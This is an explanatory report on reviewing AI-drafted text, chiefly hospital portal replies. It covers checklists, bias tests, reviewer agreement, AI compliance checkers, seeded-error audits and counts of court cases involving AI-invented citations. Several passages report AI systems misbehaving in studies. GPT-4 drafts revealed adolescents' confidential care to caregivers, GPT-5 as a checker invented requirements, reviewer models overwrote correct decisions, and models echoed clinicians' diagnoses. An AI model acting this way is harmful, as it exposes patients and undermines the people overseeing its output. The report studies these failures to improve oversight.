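Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested models against written policies, including those AI companies publish for their own products. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the strict rules that apply to it in OpenAI's policy, while two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of the strict rules in Anthropic's. These figures are not a fair ranking of the companies, because the policies differ in difficulty, the questions included deliberate pressure to break the rules, and the main judge was itself a Claude model.

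### Turning norms into questions

The hospital should list the norms that apply to portal replies, grouped by source, and then turn each into a question that someone can answer from evidence, because a reviewer can't check a draft against "professional standards" in general.

| Origin | Norm | Question for the reviewer | Evidence | Who decides unclear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Protect adolescents' confidential care | Could a parent read this, and does it mention such care? | Message, account, record | Privacy officer |
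| Professional code | Get the necessary facts before advising | Does the advice depend on something nobody has asked? | Message, record | Treating doctor |
| Patient's wishes | No test results by message | Does the reply contain a result? | Contact preferences | Treating doctor |
| House rule | The pharmacist handles repeat prescriptions | Does the reply promise one? | Clinic's written procedure | Clinic manager |
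| Standards of the genre | Answer what the patient asked | Does the reply address every question? | Patient's message | Treating doctor |

(A law firm's list would have its client's instructions in the third row, and a newspaper's would have promises to sources.)

Some questions on the list have a definite answer that any trained member of staff can check, such as whether the reply contains a test result. Others are matters of judgment, such as whether a reply is too blunt, and two competent people with the same evidence could reasonably disagree. The hospital should mark these judgment questions on the list and name the person who decides them. Otherwise the decision falls to whoever is reviewing, and patients with similar messages get different treatment. Recording the decisions also helps, because the answer to a recurring question can become a house rule.

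A reviewer can check only some of the norms on the list by reading the draft. Anichkov and colleagues examined 745 clauses from professional codes and judged that a text could breach only about one in five. Many of the rest stated no rule. Rhodes and Singer found that an AI system could comply with or violate only 25% of the duties in financial conduct regulations within a single response. Duties such as keeping records or obtaining consent concern what people do, so the reviewer has to look for evidence outside the draft, such as a consent form.

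### Confidentiality

Gabriel Tse and colleagues at Stanford had GPT-4 draft replies to 300 messages from the portal accounts of patients aged 12 to 17 and their caregivers. According to Healio's *AI identified patient messages sent by proxies, but also broke confidentiality* (2024), the model recognised 76% of the messages caregivers had sent. Two of its replies gave a caregiver confidential information they had not asked for.

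Two in 300 is about 0.7%, with a 95% interval from 0.2% to 2.4%. A hospital that answers 1,000 such messages a week could expect about seven breaches, but might have as few as two or as many as 24. A single breach can do lasting harm, since adolescents who fear their parents will find out may avoid care for pregnancy, infections or mental illness.

The reviewer should check whether the draft raises a sensitive subject that the sender did not mention. The reviewer should also check who is writing, because phrases such as "my daughter" reveal a parent even when the message comes from the child's account. The account name is weak evidence of who wrote the message, since guardians directly access 64% to 76% of adolescents' accounts, according to research cited by Liang and colleagues. Even if a girl wrote the message herself, her mother might read the reply, so it may be safer to discuss contraception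 by phone.

Software can help with a question this narrow. Liang and colleagues asked a model only to decide whether a guardian had written each of 2,088 messages. HealthDay's *AI Can Identify Guardian Authorship of Messages in Teen Patient Portal* reports that the model recognised 98.1% of the guardians' messages and 88.4% of the patients' own. It missed about 28 guardian messages and attributed about 68 patient messages to guardians. If the hospital used the model to hold messages for a closer look, mistaking a patient for a guardian would waste a little time, while missing a guardian could expose a patient's secret.

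Confidential information about someone else is another sign that a draft may violate professional norms. Chen and colleagues' list of errors includes data from the wrong patient's chart and the wrong name in the greeting. A reviewer who finds a stray name or an unfamiliar diagnosis should check where the rest of the draft came from.

### Candor, warnings and missing questions

Candor means telling people what they need to know even when it is unwelcome. Suppose a patient asks why a blood test took three weeks, and the draft says only that the result is now available and normal. This is true, but it leaves out that the laboratory lost the first sample. A smooth summary where the reader would expect an explanation is a sign of such an omission. Reviewers can ask what the patient would be angry to discover later. They should also check that people did what the draft says they did, as in "I have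 reviewed your scan".

Doctors who advise a patient to wait or treat a problem at home should normally explain which symptoms would require urgent care. A draft that recommends rest and fluids but doesn't say when to call again lacks this warning. Chen and colleagues used a model to compare drafts that clinicians had used with drafts they had discarded. The used drafts contained fewer errors overall (0.27 per draft against 0.69), but missing warnings and missed referrals to more urgent care were slightly more common in them. These last two differences were about one percentage point or less, and there were only 132 used drafts, so chance could explain them. Still, they fit the earlier evidence that reviewers often miss omissions.

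A draft reply can be factually accurate and still be inadequate because it gives advice when it should ask a question. In the Dartmouth study discussed earlier, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux wrote that she still felt nauseous. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the AI draft suggested changing her diet, while her doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

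Lee and colleagues found problems with information gathering, such as redundant or misplaced questions, in 60 of 201 drafts. The tool used GPT-3.5, so the rate is probably out of date. A reviewer can look for advice that depends on the patient's answer to an obvious question. If neither the message nor the record contains that answer, the reply should include the question.

### Tone and plagiarism

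AI drafts often score well for empathy. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covered 23 studies and found that raters frequently preferred the style of AI drafts to that of clinicians' replies. But one of the studies, of 50 angry or unhappy messages, found that AI replies could escalate the conversation.

To check a draft's tone, the reviewer should first read the patient's message and note what the patient seems worried about. A cheerful opening followed by bad news is a sign of trouble, as is an expression of sympathy that would fit any message.

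After changing a draft's style, the reviewer should check the facts again. Pakull, Bender and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, used a model to explain cancer specialists' recommendations to patients in plain German. When they gave the model examples of the hospital's style, its letters scored better on most automatic measures, but oncologists found potentially harmful errors in 10 of 25, compared with 5 of 25 without the examples. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is large enough to justify rechecking the facts.

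Plagiarism is the use of someone else's words or ideas without credit. One sign is a passage noticeably more polished or specific than the text around it. The reviewer can search for a distinctive phrase from the passage, in quotation marks, to see whether the same words appear elsewhere. Whether a match breaks a rule depends on the genre. A doctor can paste the hospital's standard advice about fever into a reply, but a journalist can't paste another paper's paragraph into an article. Copied ideas are harder to find because no phrase will match, so the reviewer has to know the field or ask where an argument came from.

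### Comparing matched cases for unfair treatment

Openly biased drafts, such as those that call a patient "difficult" or make assumptions about their background, seem to be rare. The physician in Chen and colleagues' study flagged bias or stigmatising language in 2 of 100 drafts. But a tool can treat people unfairly without writing anything objectionable. For example, it might offer one patient an appointment this week and advise another to wait. Each reply may be reasonable on its own, so only comparing replies across patients would show whether those with foreign names are told to wait more often.

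In this invented example, the hospital can test for the problem by taking 200 real messages, removing identifying details, and making two versions of each that differ only in the patient's name. The tool drafts a reply to both versions, and a reviewer who doesn't know which is which records whether each reply offers an appointment.

| Which version gets an appointment | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both | 95 |
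| Neither | 75 |
| Only the version with a local name | 25 |
| Only the version with a foreign name | 5 |

The tool offers an appointment to 60% of patients with local names and 50% of those with foreign names. The replies differ in 30 pairs, and in 25 of these the tool offers an appointment only to the patient with the local name. A model can answer the same message differently each time, so some differences would occur even without bias, but they should favor each group equally often. If names made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 3,000 tests.

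A reviewer who read only the 200 replies to one group would have found nothing wrong. Even one who saw both replies to the same message couldn't have told bias from random variation.

The two versions should differ only in a detail that shouldn't affect the reply. The nauseous patient's sex is not such a detail, because the question about pregnancy would no longer make sense if the patient were a man. Deciding which differences between the replies are legitimate takes judgment, so the hospital should do it before seeing the results.

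The test covers the tool's drafts, but doctors may add or remove bias when they edit them. The hospital can check the replies patients actually receive by comparing those sent in past cases with similar symptoms and urgency. This is weaker evidence, because patients with similar records may differ in ways the records don't show.

### When two reviewers disagree

Suppose two doctors separately read the same 100 drafts and flag those with an unsuitable tone.

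| | Second doctor flags | Second doctor passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor flags | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| First doctor passes | 6 | 80 | 86 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

They agree on 88 drafts, which sounds good. But each doctor passes most drafts, so they would often agree even if they flagged drafts at random. Both would then flag 0.14 × 0.14, or 2%, and both would pass 0.86 × 0.86, or 74%, which makes about 76% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

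kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.76) ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, when one doctor flags a draft, the other flags it only 8 times out of 14, so whether a reply gets changed depends a lot on who reads it. Real reviewers can have similar levels of agreement. In Lee and colleagues' study, two doctors who had already worked through half of the drafts together had kappas of 0.55 and 0.59 on the rest.

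Kappa also depends on how common violations are. If the doctors had flagged the same 44 drafts and passed the same 44, they would still have agreed on 88, but kappa would be 0.76. When nearly everything gets the same label, kappa can fall to zero despite very high agreement. Anichkov and colleagues therefore relied mainly on Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. In the example with 14 flags each, AC1 is 0.84. A supplier could describe the same results as 88%, 0.84 or 0.50, so a buyer should ask for the four counts.

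None of these figures shows who is right. Two doctors who both forget to look for missing warnings will agree perfectly about them. The most useful next step is to discuss the 12 disputed drafts. If one doctor overlooked something in the patient's message, the rule is fine and the doctor missed a violation. If the doctors understood the rule differently, its owner should reword it. If they agree on the facts and the rule but still reach different conclusions, the person named on the checklist decides.

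### Using models as compliance checkers

A model can check every draft against every rule on the list, and can do so well under good conditions. Anichkov and colleagues showed their judging model one clause at a time, along with the situation, the request and the answer. On 1,200 answers, its verdicts about violations agreed closely (kappa 0.84, AC1 0.92) with those of human specialists, whose disagreements an adjudicator had settled. When the researchers replaced the clause with one from another profession, 91% of the violation verdicts they retested changed to "not violated", so the model was evidently using the clause.

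Other checkers seem to rely on a general sense of what is acceptable. In *Verdict Without the Rule*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) gave five older open models real compliance cases and then altered the rule. Deleting it changed only 5% of the verdicts, and reversing its obligations changed 7%. Four of the models were still right about 90% of the time, probably because most cases were easy to judge without reading the rule. The fifth, built specifically to screen content, was right 51% of the time, which is about chance.

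Good results on common-sense rules don't show that a checker will enforce house rules, the ones specific to an organization. A model can infer that a hospital shouldn't reveal a patient's secrets, but not that the pharmacist handles repeat prescriptions. The hospital can test whether the checker applies a house rule by reversing the rule and running the same drafts again. If the verdicts stay the same, the checker isn't applying it.

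Models also have trouble choosing the right rule. For *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) planted violations in simulated customer service conversations, selecting ones that a model had failed to notice. In the healthcare conversations, Gemini 3 Pro flagged 95% of the violations and GPT-5 flagged 78%. But Gemini judged every turn correctly, including which rule applied, in only 57% of these conversations, and GPT-5 did so in 28%. Applying the wrong rule was the most common cause of GPT-5's errors. GPT-5 also invented requirements when the agent had complied, and in healthcare it often overlooked a required step that the agent had skipped. Asking about one rule at a time, as Anichkov and colleagues did, avoids much of the difficulty of choosing the right rule.

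On real patient messages, checkers have been less reliable. Chen and colleagues compared two with a physician who reviewed 100 AI drafts.

| | Basic checker | Checker shown similar past replies | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 43 | 36 | 57 |
| Share of the physician's specific errors found | 29% | 58% | |
| Share of flags that matched the physician's | 23% | 44% | |
| Drafts flagged for privacy | 4 | 7 | 0 |

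(The sample deliberately included many drafts that a checker had already flagged, so 57% is not the usual error rate.)

Past replies helped, presumably because they show how the clinic does things, even where nobody has written it down. Still, more than half of the better checker's flags didn't match the physician's. Some of those may have been correct, since the comparison relied on one physician.

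Checkers also err in different directions. In *PROBE* (2026), a model judging the actions of AI agents flagged 77% of the cases, and on one critical policy every flag was wrong. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), some models rated compliance with the EU's AI Act more generously than human experts did. Small changes in wording can also change a verdict. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), one verdict switched from unsafe to safe when "must not" was replaced with "is prohibited from". Rhodes and Singer found that changing the judging model could move a system's compliance score by as much as 22 percentage points. A hospital that replaces its checker may see its reported violation rate jump even though the drafts haven't changed.

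A checker that rewrites drafts can also spoil correct ones. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, had two small models review decisions in an artificial policy task. When a reviewer's recommendation automatically replaced the original, each model spoiled 85 of 96 correct decisions. Ali then allowed a replacement only if the reviewer correctly showed which constraint the original decision broke and that the replacement met it. No correct decision changed, and the reviewers repaired violations just as well, but the restriction also blocked improvements to decisions that broke no rule. For portal replies, the hospital could have the checker name the rule it thinks a draft breaks and leave the rewriting to the doctor.

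## Organising and testing the reviewers' work

A hospital that adopts a drafting tool has to decide what its doctors see first, how many letters each doctor reviews and whether anyone looks at a letter twice. Researchers have tested several of these choices. Some measures make reviewers reject more wrong output, but reviewers often also reject more correct output or take longer. A manager therefore needs to know the drawbacks of each measure and test it on the hospital's own reviewers.

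### Forming a view first

People stay close to an answer they have already seen, so one remedy is to make them commit to their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) tested this and two similar measures on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see them.

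| | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Right ingredient overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 8% | 56% |
| Choose first, wait or click | 27% | 57% |

The delay reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. But overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must also have rejected more of the good suggestions. The three kinds of delay did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show that choosing first works better than simply waiting.

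*Who Goes First?* (2022) found a similar effect in veterinary radiologists. They agreed with an AI more often when they saw its findings together with the X-ray than when they had made a provisional decision first.

With a language model, it mattered less whether reviewers formed their own view first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 US doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about nine points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among doctors who followed the instructions, those who saw it first took 631 seconds per case, and those who formed their own view first took 723. However, the AI alone scored higher than the unaided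 doctors, so following it was usually a good idea. Forming a view first should help more where the AI makes errors that the reviewer could have avoided.

The reviewer should also not show that first view to the AI. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. They told the models to do their own analysis, but sometimes included a doctor's list of possible diagnoses in the prompt. With an expert's list, the share of answers that shared at least three diagnoses with it rose from 66% to 94%. When the list lacked the correct diagnosis, the models became less likely to give that diagnosis, by 5 percentage points on average and 30 for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro was almost unaffected. A doctor who gives the tool an opinion and gets the same opinion back may mistake it for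 independent confirmation.

For a discharge letter, the first view can be the short list of expected contents that helps reviewers find omissions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which the software hides the AI's answer until the accountant has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence and a confidence level. The paper leaves open whether this would reduce harmful reliance on the AI or only make people cling to their own mistakes.

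Another option is to show people the draft but make them answer a question about it before they accept it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. People who had to identify the plan's assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and those who had to say what would happen if a step changed accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from people who got no question. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful, so asking staff which prompt they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

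### Explanations and links to sources

An explanation helps a reviewer catch errors if it makes the answer easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) showed this with mazes that had four possible exits. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the largest mazes, drawing the AI's route on the maze made people less likely to accept a wrong exit, because they could see where the route went through a wall. Describing the route in words ("left, up, right") did not help, because people had to trace it themselves. In the smallest mazes, the drawn route made no difference, because checking was already easy.

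A language model's explanation is usually more like the written route, because the reader has to check it too. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions and showed them a model's answer with or without an explanation and links to sources.

| Shown with the AI's answer | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
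|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people agree with the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Links helped in both cases, but adding an explanation removed most of their benefit when the AI was wrong. Explanations that contradicted themselves were an exception, as people rejected 30% of the wrong answers that came with them, compared with 17% when the explanation was consistent.

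Links are of limited benefit because many people never open them. In this experiment, 189 of 308 participants opened none. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them. Those who opened a source also spent about twice as long per question. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be because more careful people opened sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students judge answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on or hovered over fewer than a quarter of the references, yet were mostly satisfied with the answers.

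Links that reviewers don't open can do harm. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from other questions. Highlighting can have a similar effect. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers faster when the supporting facts were highlighted, but were also more inclined to believe the answers were right.

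A hospital should therefore make the source hard to miss. The software could show the line from the drug chart beside the dose in the letter, so that the reviewer can compare them at a glance. This resembles the search results and quotations that initially helped the fact-checkers in Jain's experiment.

The hospital can also reduce the amount of text to check. Pakull and colleagues put the fixed parts of their patient letters in a template that the model could not alter, so the oncologists had to review only the generated passages. They found errors in 16% of the paragraphs they annotated, which means those passages still needed careful review.

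### Marking uncertain passages

Highlighting the words an AI is unsure about has had disappointing results as a way to direct attention. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight medical questions and a model's answers, half of them wrong. Some participants saw a single uncertainty score for each answer, others a score for each step of the reasoning, and others a highlight on each uncertain word.

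Highlighting words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. With a score on each step, people clicked a link for 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web for 25%, down from 34%. None of the three displays improved accuracy. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, an old model that was often confident when wrong, so better scores might produce better results. But any model's scores could reduce outside checking, because people may rely on them instead of checking the source.

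In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), highlighting made people more sceptical. On difficult logic questions, participants who disagreed with bad advice from GPT-4o kept their own answer 62% of the time with highlighting and 44% without it. With highlighting, participants also seemed to follow good advice less often (52% against 66%), though that difference could be chance. Their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. A plain reminder to verify the answer gave a better balance on these questions, but not on a second task, estimating numbers. The researchers warn that people may learn to ignore such a reminder if they see it every day. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, likewise cites alert fatigue among physicians.

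*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages, warns that readers may also assume somebody has checked the unmarked text. The method's scores are least useful when a model makes the same false claim every time, because the claim then looks certain. If the hospital uses highlights, doctors should start with the marked passages but still check every high-risk claim.

### Labelling the text as an early draft

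Atlassian, a company that sells workplace software, tested whether polished writing makes a document harder to review. It asked 903 office workers to evaluate a proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal had two planted flaws. It did not explain how employees would find the new self-help website, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by the number of requests.

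One group read rough notes, another read an AI-polished version, and a third read the polished version labelled "Status: Early Draft" with a request for feedback. Readers of the unlabelled polished version were 22% less likely than readers of the rough notes to notice the first flaw and 15% less likely to notice the second, even though they spent 62% more time on the review. The label almost entirely removed the effect. Managers and people over 45 noticed the flaws about equally often in the rough and polished versions.

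Atlassian has a commercial interest in how people use AI at work. Its article doesn't give the share of people who found each flaw, so readers can't calculate a catch rate. The third group received both a label and a request for criticism, and either could have caused the improvement. The flaws were weaknesses in a plan, which are different from a wrong dose in an otherwise sound letter.

Still, a label takes almost no effort to add. The hospital could show "AI draft, not yet checked" above each letter until the doctor has compared it with the record. The hospital would have to find out in its own test whether the label still works after the doctor has seen it 500 times.

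### Limiting the volume

AI tools can produce text much faster than people can check it. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, describe workplaces where someone generates a 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and an expert then needs hours to correct it. They estimate that authors used to do about 80% of the work on a document and reviewers 20%, and that these shares have reversed. Some reviewers cope by letting problems through. The paper is a comment piece that draws on an industry panel, so the percentages are only illustrative.

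A manager can calculate a daily limit on reviews from the time a proper check takes, though there seems to be no good trial of such limits. A doctor who has two hours a day for review and needs 12 minutes to compare a letter with the record can check ten letters. If 30 arrive, the doctor could spend four minutes on each, or check ten properly and leave 20 unread.

If a four-minute reading catches 20% of the errors and a full check catches 60%, both approaches remove the same number of errors when the ten letters are a random sample. If the hospital chooses the ten by stakes and confidence, the full checks should do more good. The hospital also knows which 20 letters nobody has checked, whereas signing all 30 after a hurried reading would hide the shortage of reviewing time. If it can't accept 20 unread letters, it needs more reviewing time or fewer AI drafts.

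### Adding a second reviewer

Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their misses were independent, because both would miss only 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. In practice, some errors are harder for everyone. Suppose half the errors are easy and half are hard, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching an easy one and a 30% chance of catching a hard one. Each reviewer still catches 60% on average, but together they catch 75%.

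In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, the majority vote of about five people was right 5.5 percentage points more often than one person. That is a modest gain for five times the work, so most organisations would want to save second reviews for high-stakes documents.

A second reviewer can also add errors. If each reviewer can change the text and independently introduces errors into 1% of correct letters, nearly 2% end up with errors. It is safer for the second reviewer to flag a problem and show the source, and for both reviewers to agree on the correction.

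The second reviewer should not know what the first one approved. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had AI models review computer code for security flaws and gave some of them false notes from an analysis tool. Models given a false note that a safety check was present found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws. False notes that a check was missing never reduced accuracy significantly, because the models tended to look for the check and find it. Telling the models to be sceptical did not reliably help. Verifying each note separately raised accuracy by 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was half as large and could have been chance.

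The same precaution makes sense for people, although the experiment did not test them. A second doctor who reads "doses already verified" in a note has a reason to skip checking the doses.

### Practice and incentives

General courses on AI have not clearly improved reviewers' catch rates, but practice at the task itself may help. In Jain's experiment, people working without AI help were right 75.1% of the time in the first round and 82.7% in a later one, after many had practised more. Some of the rise may also be due to weaker participants dropping out. For doctors, the closest equivalent would be regular sessions reviewing real AI drafts with known errors, where they learn straight away what they missed.

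Money can make people check more carefully. In one of Vasconcelos's maze experiments, 114 people earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer, and they accepted fewer wrong exits when the reward was higher. A hospital is unlikely to pay doctors per letter, but the measures it uses to praise or criticise them can have a similar effect. Counting approved letters rewards speed, while counting corrections rewards needless changes. A fairer score combines the share of known errors that a doctor catches with the share of correct letters that the doctor leaves correct.

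### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

To get that score, someone other than the reviewers takes letters that have passed a thorough check, puts one known error in each, and adds them to the normal queue. The software must hold these letters back after review so that no planted error reaches a patient.

Suppose the hospital plants 50 errors and the doctors catch 30. The catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 72%. During the same period, the doctors also find 12 natural errors, which the AI made by itself. If they catch natural errors at the same rate, then

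natural errors that existed = errors found ÷ catch rate = 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20

The doctors therefore missed about eight natural errors. The ends of the interval for the catch rate give a total of 17 to 26 natural errors, but the true uncertainty is wider because the number the doctors found also varies by chance.

This calculation fails if the seeds are easier or harder to catch than the AI's own errors. The next table has the same totals as before, but the hospital has separated two types of error.

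| Type of error | Seeds caught | Catch rate | Natural errors found | Natural errors estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 20 of 25 | 80% | 4 | 5 |
| Missing warning | 10 of 25 | 40% | 8 | 20 |
| Both types combined | 30 of 50 | 60% | 12 | 20 |

The separate estimates add up to 25 natural errors, compared with the combined estimate of 20. The combined estimate is too low because half the seeds were wrong doses, which are easy to catch, while most of the natural errors were missing warnings. These estimates are rough because there were so few errors of each type, but they show why the mix of seeds should match the mix of real errors.

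The best seeded errors are copies of mistakes the tool has made. Ghosh and colleagues, who had to invent theirs, chose errors that an AI could plausibly make and carried each one through from the plan to the draft. A hospital should also carry each seeded error through the whole letter. If the tool had misread a dose, the wrong figure would probably appear everywhere in the letter, so changing the dose in only one place creates a contradiction that reveals the error was planted.

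Too many seeds also distort the result. If 20 of 1,000 ordinary letters are wrong and the hospital adds 50 seeded ones, the share with an error rises from 2% to nearly 7%. People catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so the measured catch rate will probably be too high. Spreading the seeds over several months reduces this problem.

The hospital should also include correct letters that look suspicious, such as one with an unusual dose that a specialist chose deliberately. If doctors "correct" these, they may be relying on what is typical instead of checking the record. These letters are harder to judge than average, so the hospital should estimate the false correction rate, s, from a random sample of correct letters.

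The hospital could also use seeds to test whether a new measure works. For example, it could put the "not yet checked" label on a random half of the letters and compare the catch rates in the two halves. But it would need about 150 seeds in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75%.

### Estimating missed errors from two reviewers

Two people who separately review the same letters can estimate how many errors both missed, without seeded errors. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks.

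Suppose the first doctor finds 24 errors and the second finds 20, with 16 in common. The first doctor found 16 of the second doctor's 20 errors, which suggests a catch rate of 80%. If 24 is 80% of the total, the total is 30. In general,

total errors = (first reviewer's errors × second reviewer's errors) ÷ errors both found = (24 × 20) ÷ 16 = 30

Together the doctors found 28 different errors (24 + 20 − 16), so about two of the estimated 30 remain. By chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from 28 to about 33. Someone must check each reported error against the record before making the estimate, because a false alarm that only one doctor raises would inflate it.

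The method assumes that one doctor finding an error doesn't make the other more or less likely to find it, so it underestimates how many errors remain when the doctors tend to miss the same ones. Suppose the earlier example has 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones. Each doctor finds 60 errors, including 45 that both find. The formula gives a total of 80. Since the doctors have found 75 different errors, the estimate is that five remain, when the true number is 25. An error that neither doctor could ever find, perhaps because the relevant test result is missing from the record, would not affect the estimate.

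Doctors who discuss the letters before recording their findings will also agree more, which lowers the estimate. If they instead divide the work, with one concentrating on doses and the other on follow-up appointments, they will find few errors in common, and the formula will greatly overestimate the number of missed errors.

Reviewers with different expertise, such as a doctor and a pharmacist, are less likely to miss the same errors, provided that both check the whole letter. It also helps to estimate easy and hard types of error separately. The hospital can then compare the result with seeded errors and with a thorough audit of a small sample. If the two-reviewer estimate is that almost no errors remain but the auditors keep finding missing warnings, the hospital should rely on the audit.

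### Signs that review has become a formality

Tests with seeded errors take months, but the review software's records can reveal some problems sooner. For example, it is a bad sign if the doctors approve nearly every draft when an audit has found more errors in the drafts than they are correcting.

Some reviews are too short for the reviewer to have opened a source. If reading a letter takes a minute and finding the drug chart takes another 30 seconds, a doctor who approves the letter in 40 seconds can't have compared the two. Average review times can hide this, because one letter left open over lunch offsets many quick approvals. It is better to count the reviews that took less than the minimum time needed to read the letter and check the source, and to look for batches of approvals at the end of a shift.

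A long review doesn't prove that someone checked properly. Atlassian's participants spent more time on the polished proposal and noticed fewer flaws. A log of whether the doctor opened the record is more informative, but it can't show whether the doctor read it.

Errors that patients or family doctors report are the clearest sign that the review is failing, because each one got past it. They are a poor measure of the total number of missed errors, since most recipients can't compare the letter with the hospital's record. For each report, the manager should find out whether anyone reviewed the letter, how long they spent on it, how many other letters they had to review that day and whether they had access to the source. If the doctor had two hours to review 30 letters, a reminder to be careful won't solve the problem.

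A reported error also makes a realistic seed, because the tool produced it and a reviewer missed it. But if all the seeds were errors that someone had already missed, the seeds would be harder to catch than the average error, and the measured catch rate would be too low.

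## Meeting legal and professional duties to check

When an AI error reaches a court, a patient or the public, the person who signed the work usually has to answer for it. Some rules require the finished work to be correct, regardless of how the signer prepared or checked it, while others require only that a person reviewed it. A careful reviewer who misses an error may therefore break one rule while complying with another.

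### What the count of court cases includes

Court decisions are the best public record of failed checks. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has collected decisions on AI-invented material since April 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 cases in late November 2026.

For a case to enter Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, the court must have found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material, and must have discussed the use of AI in more than a passing reference. An opponent's accusation is not enough, although Charlotin makes an exception for some decisions in which the court never confirmed that anyone had used AI. The database does not try to cover every fake citation, and it misses those that no court noticed or that a judge dealt with privately.

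In some of the 2,334 cases, the court issued only a warning, not a sanction. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, while more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. Vaquill, which sells legal data, downloaded the database on 12 October 2026 and counted the US decisions involving lawyers.

| Year of decision | US decisions involving lawyers |
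|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 |
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to 12 October | 361 |

The number of cases has fallen recently, though the yearly totals don't show it. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. The last figure covers little more than half a quarter, and Charlotin may still find more decisions from that period, so the earlier fall is stronger evidence of a decline. Charlotin attributes that fall largely to better AI models and tools.

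### Why the count is not an error rate

Nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fake citations went unnoticed, and the number of court decisions about fake citations can't show either. That number is roughly the number of AI-assisted filings, multiplied by the share that contain a fake citation, multiplied by the share of those that a court notices and writes about. Very different combinations of these three factors could produce the same count.

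| AI-assisted filings | Share with a fake citation | Share that a court writes about | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 10% | 1% | 400 |
| 400,000 | 1% | 10% | 400 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.1% | 10% | 400 |

Even if the second column were known, it would show only the rate of errors left in these filings after whatever check the signer made. It would not show how often the AI was wrong or how many errors lawyers caught.

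The same problem affects the trend. Suppose AI-assisted filings grew by half between the first and third quarters, and courts discussed the same proportion of those with fake citations in both quarters. The share of AI-assisted filings with a fake citation would then have fallen by about 46%, compared with the 19% fall in cases. But courts may also have stopped writing about a familiar problem. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) quotes judges who resented the time fake citations took, and Charlotin, who was then adding five or six cases a day, admitted the work was "a bit too much".

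Different collectors also get different totals. In early June 2026, when Charlotin had 1,058 US cases, UNC Law Library found 889 decisions with a warning about such citations on the legal database Lexis and 797 on its rival Westlaw. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered. He may be right, but his database can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if most fake citations went unnoticed.

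### What happens to the people who file them

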